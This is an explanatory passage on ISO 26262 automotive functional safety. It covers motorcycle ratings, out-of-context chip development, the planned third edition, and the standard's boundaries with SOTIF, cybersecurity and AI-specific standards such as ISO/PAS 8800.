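No motorcycle system therefore has to meet ASIL D. Suppose a fault in the anti-lock brakes could lock the front wheel at speed, and the team rates this S3, E4 and C3. With that rating, random hardware failures would be allowed to violate the safety goal no more than once in 100 million hours in a car, but once in 10 million hours on a motorcycle. If 100,000 such motorcycles each ran for 100 hours a year, the car limit would allow one such failure across the fleet every ten years, and the motorcycle limit would allow one every year.

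The drafters justified the conversion by arguing that the measures required at each ASIL reflect the state of the art for cars, which differs from that for motorcycles. ISO 26262 gives this argument some support, because it defines an unreasonable risk as one that society judges unacceptable "in a certain context", and society accepts risks from motorcycling that it would not accept from a family car. Motorcyclists also have so little protection that, without the conversion, many faults would get the highest ratings and bring requirements that no motorcycle on the market had met.

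However, the state of the art only describes what makers already do, which doesn't show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Much of the risk in motorcycling comes from having two wheels and no bodywork. Riders can see that risk and choose to take it, but they don't choose the risk of a faulty brake controller. The conversion is best understood as a compromise that let an industry with little history of formal functional safety adopt the standard without first redesigning its products.

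Part 12 also adapts how controllability is rated. A car maker can put ordinary drivers on a test track and see how many cope with a fault. Testing ordinary motorcycle riders with a locked front wheel would injure people, so the guidance in Part 12 uses expert riders to judge how a typical rider would manage.

### A microcontroller without a car

The airbag system in the last section contained two microcontrollers. Their manufacturer probably did not design them for that airbag, and may have sold the same chip for engines, door locks and washing machines. But the ASIL comes from a hazardous event in a particular vehicle, so a chip maker working alone has no safety goal to derive requirements from.

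ISO's answer is the safety element out of context, an element that its maker develops for assumed safety requirements. The maker begins by guessing what a future customer will need. For a microcontroller, the assumptions might be:

- The strictest safety requirement on the chip will be ASIL D.
- The chip may use up a tenth of the limit on random hardware failures, or one dangerous failure per billion hours.
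- A separate timer outside the chip, called a watchdog, will reset the chip within 10 milliseconds if its program hangs.

The maker designs and tests the chip against these assumptions and gives them to the customer with the chip. The customer must compare them with the requirements of the real item. If the airbag's designers had planned a watchdog that took 100 milliseconds, the third assumption would be false. A program that hung at the start of a crash could then fail to fire the airbag within the required 45 milliseconds. The designers would have to fit a faster watchdog, choose another chip or show that some other measure compensates for the difference.

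A chip that its maker advertises as "ASIL D" is therefore not safe by itself. ISO uses "ASIL capability" to mean the ability to meet assumed requirements at a given level, which gives no assurance in a car where the assumptions are wrong. Ward complains that people in the industry use "ASIL" too readily without its context. Lorry suppliers use the same method when they develop a brake or a gearbox before they have a buyer. Kellom and colleagues note that the vehicle maker must match the supplier's assumed requirements to those of the actual vehicle.

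Part 10 of the first edition (2012) gave chip makers a general explanation of this method and an annex on microcontrollers. The second edition replaced the annex with a whole volume, Part 11, which also covers analogue circuits, programmable logic, multi-core processors and sensors. ISO (2018) describes Part 11 as having "an informative character only" and says that other interpretations may also fulfil the requirements in the rest of the standard. Chip makers still have to satisfy Part 5, and Part 11 offers guidance on how to do so.

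One of its main subjects is the base failure rate, the rate at which a piece of hardware fails in a given use, before anyone counts the benefit of safety mechanisms. Engineers can take it from reliability handbooks, from field returns or from tests. In a typical test, the maker runs chips at high temperature so that they age faster. For many failure processes the speed-up is

exp[(E/k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

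where T₁ is the temperature in use and T₂ the temperature in the test, both in kelvin, k is Boltzmann's constant, and E is an energy that depends on the failure process.

Suppose a maker runs 1,000 chips for 1,000 hours at 125 °C and none of them fails. If E is 0.7 electronvolts and the chip will run at 55 °C in the car, the speed-up is about 78, so the test is equivalent to about 78 million hours of use. The maker can conclude with 60% confidence that the chip fails less than about 12 times per billion hours. If safety mechanisms catch 99% of failures, the rate of dangerous failures is less than about 0.12 per billion hours, well below the assumed limit of one.

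But if a customer mounts the same chip next to the engine, where it runs at 85 °C, the speed-up is only about 10. The test then supports a failure rate of no better than about 94 per billion hours. The safety mechanisms reduce that to 0.94, only just inside the limit.

Part 11 also covers intellectual property blocks. These are ready-made designs for part of a chip, such as a processor core, that one company licenses to another. The core's designer is even further from the car than the chip maker, and may also have to develop its product out of context. The chip maker then checks the assumptions behind the core, the control unit maker checks those behind the chip, and the car maker checks those behind the control unit. An error at any step can make the later analysis wrong, even if everyone after that does their work correctly.

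Chips also make dependent failures more likely, meaning failures that are not statistically independent. ISO gives the example of a system that compares two temperature sensors and switches to a safe state if they differ by 5 °C or more. If both sensors read 20 °C too low, the difference is zero and the system does not detect the error. Similarly, a chip may run the same program on two processor cores in lockstep while a circuit compares their outputs at every cycle. A fault in one core shows up as a mismatch, but both cores sit on the same silicon and may share a clock and a power supply, so one disturbance can corrupt both in the same way. Designers can reduce this risk by running one core a few cycles behind the other, so that a single voltage dip affects each core at a different point in the program.

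### The other changes of 2018

The 2018 foreword lists several changes that apply to every kind of vehicle. ISO wrote more detailed objectives for the clauses and tied the independent reviews to them. An assessor now checks whether the work achieves the objective behind a requirement, as well as whether the team has met the requirement. This was meant to discourage box-ticking, but Ward still saw "tick box" mentalities in the industry in January 2024.

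ISO also added requirements for managing safety anomalies, so that a team records and resolves safety concerns that come up during development. It added references to cybersecurity, because an attacker can cause some of the same hazards as a fault. It also added guidance on fault tolerance, which matters for functions such as steering that a car can't safely switch off, and expanded the guidance on software tools, software safety analysis and model-based software development.

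The foreword also lists "updated target values for hardware architecture metrics" but doesn't specify which values changed. The main targets, including the ASIL D figures for the airbag's hardware, are the same in both editions.

The rule for older systems changed more clearly. Under the first edition, a company that altered a system released before the standard existed had to apply ISO 26262 only to the modifications. Under the second, the company adjusts the safety lifecycle to suit the alteration. This works better for small changes with wide effects, such as a new sensor that might need only a few lines of new code but send its readings to a dozen old functions.

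### The third edition

Work on a third edition is well advanced. DIN gives 21 October 2024 as the start date of the projects for Part 1 (vocabulary) and several other parts. Part 12 (motorcycles) and Part 11 (semiconductors) each have their own project, so ISO evidently plans to keep them as separate volumes. The comment periods on the second working draft of Part 1 and on the draft of Part 11 both closed on 3 March 2026. Part 11 remains guidance in the draft.

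At least three parts have since advanced further in the revision. On 14 October 2026 ISO opened a 12-week ballot on the draft international standards for Part 5 (hardware), Part 8 (supporting processes) and Part 10 (general guidelines), so the ballot should close in early January 2027. All three drafts cover the same vehicles as the 2018 edition and still exclude mopeds. ISO requires 75% approval at this stage and again in a later vote on the final text (ISO, 2026).

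One problem for the drafters is how to treat existing software. Ward points out that the current rules for qualifying software components were written for simpler uses, while car makers now want to build on large programs such as the Linux operating system, which was not written to any automotive safety standard. ISO has published a separate specification for this, ISO/PAS 8926, and Ward lists its integration into the new edition as an open question.

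In January 2024 Ward expected publication in the last quarter of 2027, "subject to change". UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) also forecast 2027.

The history of the second edition suggests that 2027 may be too early for the third. A catalogue entry for ISO (2011) shows that the second edition's draft international standard was available in July 2016, 29 months before publication. Ward's date would leave less than 15 months from the opening of the October ballot. If the third edition also took 29 months, it would appear in about March 2029.

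## Which hazards fall inside the standard and which fall outside

The second edition extended ISO 26262 to many more vehicles, but the standard still covers only hazards from malfunctioning electronics. Cars have many other hazards, including some from electronics that work exactly as designed.

### The scope clause, term by term

ISO 26262 defines harm as physical injury or damage to people's health. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* points out that this leaves out damage to property, including the car itself. If a faulty controller slowly ruins the battery without endangering anyone, the engineers don't need a safety goal for it.

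The standard covers only electrical and electronic (E/E) systems, so it applies to the electronic controller that regulates the pressure in a brake hose, but not to a hose that bursts because its rubber has perished.

Malfunctioning behaviour means a failure or unintended behaviour of an item "with respect to the design intent". Engineers therefore compare what the item did with what its designers meant it to do, rather than with the safest thing it could have done. The scope includes malfunctions in how systems interact, such as when a parking assistant and a cruise control send the engine contradictory commands.

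ISO 26262 therefore does not address nominal performance, meaning how well a system does its job when nothing is wrong. The 2011 edition of Part 8 gives brake systems and adaptive cruise control as examples. Suppose a maker designs a car to stop from 100 km/h in 45 metres. Brake standards and regulations determine whether that distance is short enough. ISO 26262 applies if a fault in the brake controller lengthens it to 60 metres.

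ISO 26262 also excludes some systems regardless of their hazards. One example is unique electronics in special vehicles, such as a joystick that a workshop builds for one driver who can't use pedals. The scope clause gives no reason, but much of the standard assumes series production, and a workshop making one joystick has no production line to control. The exclusion covers only the joystick, so the car's ordinary airbag stays in scope.

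The other exclusion covers systems that makers had already released or begun to develop when the edition came out. A team that started work on a steering system in mid-2018 could put it on the road in 2021 without applying the second edition. The exclusion depends on timing, not on how safe the steering is. It spares companies from restarting projects halfway through, but it also means some new cars can be built to older rules.

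Four constructed cases show where the limits run.

### A battery fire

Two electric cars catch fire while charging. In one, a metal particle left in a battery cell at the factory has pierced the layer between the electrodes and short-circuited the cell. In the other, a faulty charge controller keeps charging a full battery. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025), overcharging can cause excessive heat, electrolyte breakdown and, in extreme cases, thermal runaway, in which a cell heats itself faster than it can cool.

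ISO 26262 excludes fire, smoke, heat, electric shock, toxicity and similar hazards unless a malfunctioning electrical or electronic system directly causes them. A battery fire caused by a defective cell is therefore outside the standard, but an identical fire caused by a faulty controller that overcharges a cell is inside it. The manufacturer has to address defective cells through battery design, factory inspection and battery tests. For the controller, the team carries out a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) and sets a safety goal, for example that the car must never charge a cell beyond its limit.

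The word "directly" leaves room for argument. Suppose the car with the defective cell also has a circuit that should detect the heat and warn the occupants to get out, and the circuit fails. The cell started the fire, but the occupants are hurt because no warning came. The sensible reading is that the circuit is in scope, because failing to do what it was designed to do is a malfunction. A team that read "directly" more strictly could leave the circuit without an ASIL.

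### Braking for a bridge

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by random hardware failures. For example, a circuit in a car's radar might fail and report an object ten metres ahead when the road is clear. The car then brakes hard on the motorway, and the car behind runs into it.

In the other car, nothing is broken and the radar meets its specification. It picks up a strong echo from a steel bridge over the road, and the software classifies the echo as a stationary lorry. If the radar sits half a metre above the road and the bridge is five metres up, the bridge is only 1.7 degrees above straight ahead from 150 metres away. A radar that can't measure such a small vertical angle can't distinguish the bridge from a lorry.

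This hazard falls under ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which defines the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies". An insufficiency can be a gap in the specification, such as a failure to consider bridges when specifying a braking function, or a component's limited performance, such as the radar's poor resolution. The circumstance that turns the insufficiency into dangerous behaviour, here the bridge, is called a triggering condition. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (Ploeg, de Gelder and colleagues, 2021) describes functional safety as looking inwards, at malfunctioning components, and SOTIF as looking outwards. Its examples of SOTIF problems include false "ghost" objects in radar data and cameras blinded by direct sunlight.

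ISO 21448 is meant for functions that depend on awareness of the surroundings through complex sensors and algorithms. It also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver reading a book while the car keeps its lane, but not deliberate abuse. ISO did not intend it for airbags or stability control, because manufacturers already have trusted ways of testing them. Manufacturers therefore still have to use ordinary safety validation to find cases where these systems behave dangerously without malfunctioning, such as an airbag that fires when the car hits a pothole.

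The border between ISO 26262 and SOTIF is also blurred, because a mistake in a specification can be a systematic failure under ISO 26262 and an insufficiency under the SOTIF standard. Suppose an engineer meant the software to ignore objects more than 4 metres above the road but typed 40. The car would not behave as its designers intended, which is a functional safety problem. If nobody had thought about bridges, the intent itself was inadequate, and the problem falls under SOTIF. Investigators could tell the two apart after a crash only if the designers had recorded what they intended.

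Engineers show that the risk is acceptable in different ways for the two hazards. For the failed circuit, they can add up component failure rates. In the bridge case no component has failed, so under ISO 21448 the team searches for triggering conditions, tests the dangerous scenarios it knows about and then looks for others. It may add a camera to confirm radar detections, restrict when the function may brake, or hand control back to the driver. It must then argue that the remaining risk from known and unknown scenarios is acceptable.

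Road mileage alone is a poor way to make that argument. To show with 95% confidence that false braking happens less than once in 100 million kilometres, a team would have to drive about 300 million kilometres without a false braking event. A hundred cars averaging 50 km/h day and night would need nearly seven years. *On the Application of ISO 26262* adds that, strictly, the team could not change the system during the test.

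Ploeg and colleagues propose a shorter method, developed for road approval in Singapore. Engineers record real traffic, break it into scenarios and estimate how quantities such as speed and distance vary. They then generate test scenarios, favouring rare and dangerous combinations. They run these in simulation and repeat a selection on a track and on the road. This makes far better use of each test, but the simulation will still omit any bridge that nobody recorded.

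### An attacker on the brakes

A remote attacker breaks into a car's mobile-data unit and sends a correctly formed braking command over the internal network. The brake controller executes it. The controller's circuits are sound and its software matches the design.

This case belongs to ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity engineering standard that ISO produced with the engineering society SAE International. One of its main steps is a threat analysis and risk assessment, in which engineers work out how somebody could attack the car and what harm would follow. In Ward's scheme, malfunctions and malicious actions both cause unintended behaviour, while SOTIF deals with intended behaviour that is unsafe.

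ISO 26262's methods for hardware failures don't suit attacks. Two independent channels rarely fail at the same moment by chance, but an attacker can corrupt both and wait until the car is in heavy traffic. Unintended braking does the same harm whether an attack or a fault causes it, so the security team can reuse much of the HARA's severity assessment. Automotive IQ's *Keeping up with design*, written while the second edition was in draft, describes a new requirement for communication between functional safety and related disciplines, mainly cybersecurity.

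Researchers disagree about how closely safety and security teams must work together. *On the Application of ISO 26262* (2018) calls security "largely orthogonal" to functional safety and concludes that engineers can tackle it independently. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) calls the threat analysis inseparable from functional safety in connected automated vehicles. The analyses can start separately, but their remedies may conflict. After a suspicious message, a security engineer may want the steering controller to stop accepting commands, while a safety engineer needs it to keep steering.

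Cybersecurity is also getting its own counterpart to the ASIL. HORIBA MIRA's *Update on ISO SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (2025) describes "cybersecurity assurance levels", which would set how rigorous the security work has to be. On its committee page, *Safety and security of electrical and electronic components in road vehicles*, the British standards body BSI lists the specification for these levels as awaiting approval and a companion report on testing as published on 25 November 2026.

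### A network that misses a pedestrian

A car's camera feeds a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers set by training on example images. At dusk the network fails to detect a pedestrian half hidden by an umbrella, and the car doesn't brake. The processor has done every calculation correctly, and the car is running the network the team built and tested.

Whether missing the pedestrian counts as a malfunction depends on how the team wrote the requirement. If the network was required to detect every pedestrian, it violated the requirement, but no developer could guarantee meeting it. If it was required to miss no more than one pedestrian in 10,000, it may have met the requirement and still missed this one. The miss then looks like a performance limitation, similar to the radar's mistake about the bridge. *The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle* (2026) accordingly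 calls ISO 21448 the framework most directly applicable to AI-based perception.

But the network is also software in a safety-related item, so Part 6 applies, even though it is poorly suited to the network. Under Part 6, a team turns safety requirements into a software architecture and then into a design for each unit, which states the unit's inputs, behaviour and error handling. Programmers then write code to match the design and test each unit against it.

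*Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020), written when ISO had no document on AI in vehicles, describes where ISO 26262's development process fails for machine learning. The first problem is in unit design. A network learns to recognise pedestrians from its training data instead of following a rule that someone wrote, and what it learns may differ from what the designers wanted. Reviewers also can't trace a requirement to particular numbers in the network the way they could to lines of code.

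Unit tests are also much less informative for neural networks. Part 6 uses coverage measures, such as the share of program statements or branches that the tests have executed. In ordinary code, an unexecuted branch may contain an untested decision. A typical image network performs the same multiplications and additions on every picture, so one photograph of an empty road could execute nearly every statement without testing whether the network detects pedestrians. Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof, is not an easy substitute. Mohseni and colleagues note that it is computationally intractable for deep networks in general, although it is manageable for small, simple models.

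A monitor can detect when a conventional program crashes or produces an impossible value. Those checks don't catch a neural network missing a pedestrian, because its output is still valid. Mohseni and colleagues warn that the network may also assign high confidence to a wrong answer.

Testing components first helps less with neural networks than with ordinary software. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) considers a team that validates a general-purpose network and then trains it further for its own task. The extra training changes the network's parameters, so the earlier validation no longer holds.

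Part 6 is still useful for learned software. A 2017 assessment by Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, as reported by Mohseni and colleagues, found that about 40% of Part 6's software safety methods did not apply to machine learning, but the rest did. The network also runs inside ordinary code, which can overwrite memory or deliver the network's output too late, and Part 6 handles such faults well.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

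In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, which deals with safety and AI in road vehicles. It covers dangerous vehicle behaviour due to "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements" (ISO, 2024). A team can therefore cover a missed pedestrian, a programming mistake and a damaged processor in one analysis of the AI system.

ISO/PAS 8800 applies alongside ISO 26262 rather than replacing it. According to Skoglund and colleagues, ISO 26262 still covers the complete item, its conventional elements and any ordinary code that prepares data for the neural network, while ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system as a whole and the trained model inside it. If the function relies on complex sensors such as cameras or radar, the team also needs ISO 21448.

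The largest addition is the treatment of data. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) defines a separate lifecycle for datasets, covering safety analysis, requirements, design, verification, validation and maintenance. For the missed pedestrian, a team might require a minimum number of training images taken at dusk, with people partly hidden, and check that the test images show different people and streets from the training images. An assessor can then examine these requirements and checks in place of the unit design that Part 6 would require.

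ISO/PAS 8800 also allows for safety requirements that turn out to be impossible to meet. Normally a requirement passes down the V-model and the software has to meet it. Skoglund and colleagues describe how the AI team may instead report that it can't find suitable data or can't show that the network copes with new conditions. The system designers can then restrict where the function operates or add a different kind of sensor.

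They can also put a monitor around the network. Skoglund and colleagues studied a neural network that estimates how full a car battery is, the quantity that went wrong in one of the battery fires above. A conventional monitor reads the battery's voltage and temperature and blocks the network's estimate if it could lead to thermal runaway. The monitor is simple enough to develop to a high integrity level under ISO 26262.

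The network keeps some of the safety requirements unless the monitor can intervene in every dangerous failure of the network. It kept some in the battery study because an estimate can, for example, stick at a plausible value, and the team then needs evidence about the network itself. A pedestrian detector would be even harder to monitor. Voltage and temperature are independent signs of a battery in trouble, but no equally simple measurement shows that a person is standing in the road.

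ISO is turning the 2024 document into a numbered series of full standards. It registered Part 1, on definitions and concepts, as a project on 7 October 2026, and BSI lists Part 2, on general requirements, at the proposal stage. The draft scope in ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety* replaces the three kinds of error with one term, "AI errors". DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, two companion reports, have been under way since 2 June 2026. For now, companies that put neural networks in cars can use the 2024 document.

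### One vehicle, several standards

A narrow scope keeps the requirements checkable. An assessor can determine whether a brake controller meets its specification. The hardware targets depend on the same limit, since a team can calculate what fraction of a circuit's failures are dangerous, but nobody can count all the bridges, umbrellas and low suns that a sensor might misread. A supplier also needs to know when its work is finished, which it could never know if the requirement were to "prevent all unsafe behaviour". The limit had little downside for the systems that ISO first had in mind. *On the Application of ISO 26262* describes SOTIF and security as trivial or minor for a traditional airbag or stability control.

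They are not minor for automatic braking. A car with a camera and a neural network would divide roughly like this:

| Part of the problem | Main standard |
|---|---|
| The braking function as a whole, its circuits and its conventional software | ISO 26262 |
| Limits of sensors that are working properly | ISO 21448 |
| The trained network and its data | ISO/PAS 8800 |
| Commands from an attacker | ISO/SAE 21434 |

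The list is longer for automated driving. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) names six documents that make up the "assurance landscape", including one for scenario-based testing and one for the overall safety case. The six do not include ISO/PAS 8800 or the cybersecurity standard.

A remedy under one standard can undo work done under another. For example, to stop false braking at bridges, the SOTIF team may decide that the car should brake only when radar and camera agree. A camera fault that used to be harmless can now disable emergency braking, so the functional safety team has to repeat its analysis. An attacker can also now prevent braking by jamming either sensor. If each team checks the design only against its own standard, all of them may approve it without anyone having examined it as a whole.

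Some people in the industry want ISO to deal with this by merging standards. Automotive IQ's *Agenda Day 1*, a conference programme from the early stages of the revision, describes whether and how to combine functional safety and SOTIF in the third edition as a "hot topic for debate". It also says their separation "is causing problems" for car makers and suppliers, though the organisers had a reason to stress the difficulty because they were selling workshops on the subject. In slides from January 2024, Ward asks how engineers should manage "dependencies, synergies and even conflicts" between the standards, but does not answer.

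UL Solutions forecast more specific changes that month, expecting the third edition to tailor Part 6 to machine learning, add guidance on training data and align with ISO/PAS 8800. It also wanted some requirements for non-electronic technology. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safetronic 2025 Final Agenda* (2025) includes a session on how to bring such technology into ISO 26262.

The 2026 drafts suggest that ISO will not merge ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, into ISO 26262 for now. ISO's listed scope for the new Part 8, which went to ballot in October, still covers only malfunctioning behaviour and excludes nominal performance. Catalogue entries sometimes repeat old wording, though, and a scope statement would not show changes inside Part 6. But ISO is also preparing a separate second edition of ISO 21448, which reached the working-draft stage in July according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended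 functionality*. It would be unlikely to do this if it meant to merge the two standards now.

ISO is relying instead on coordination. According to Fraunhofer IKS's *Interview with Moritz Schneider*, one working group develops both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, and its convenor since late 2025, Schneider of BMW, also takes part in the group on AI. In May 2025, ISO published ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification for automated driving meant to sit above the separate standards. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes it as extending ISO 26262's principles to vehicles in which the driver is no longer the fallback, incorporating SOTIF, and treating AI algorithms as components that need their own safety evidence. BSI expects drafting of a new version to begin in February 2027.
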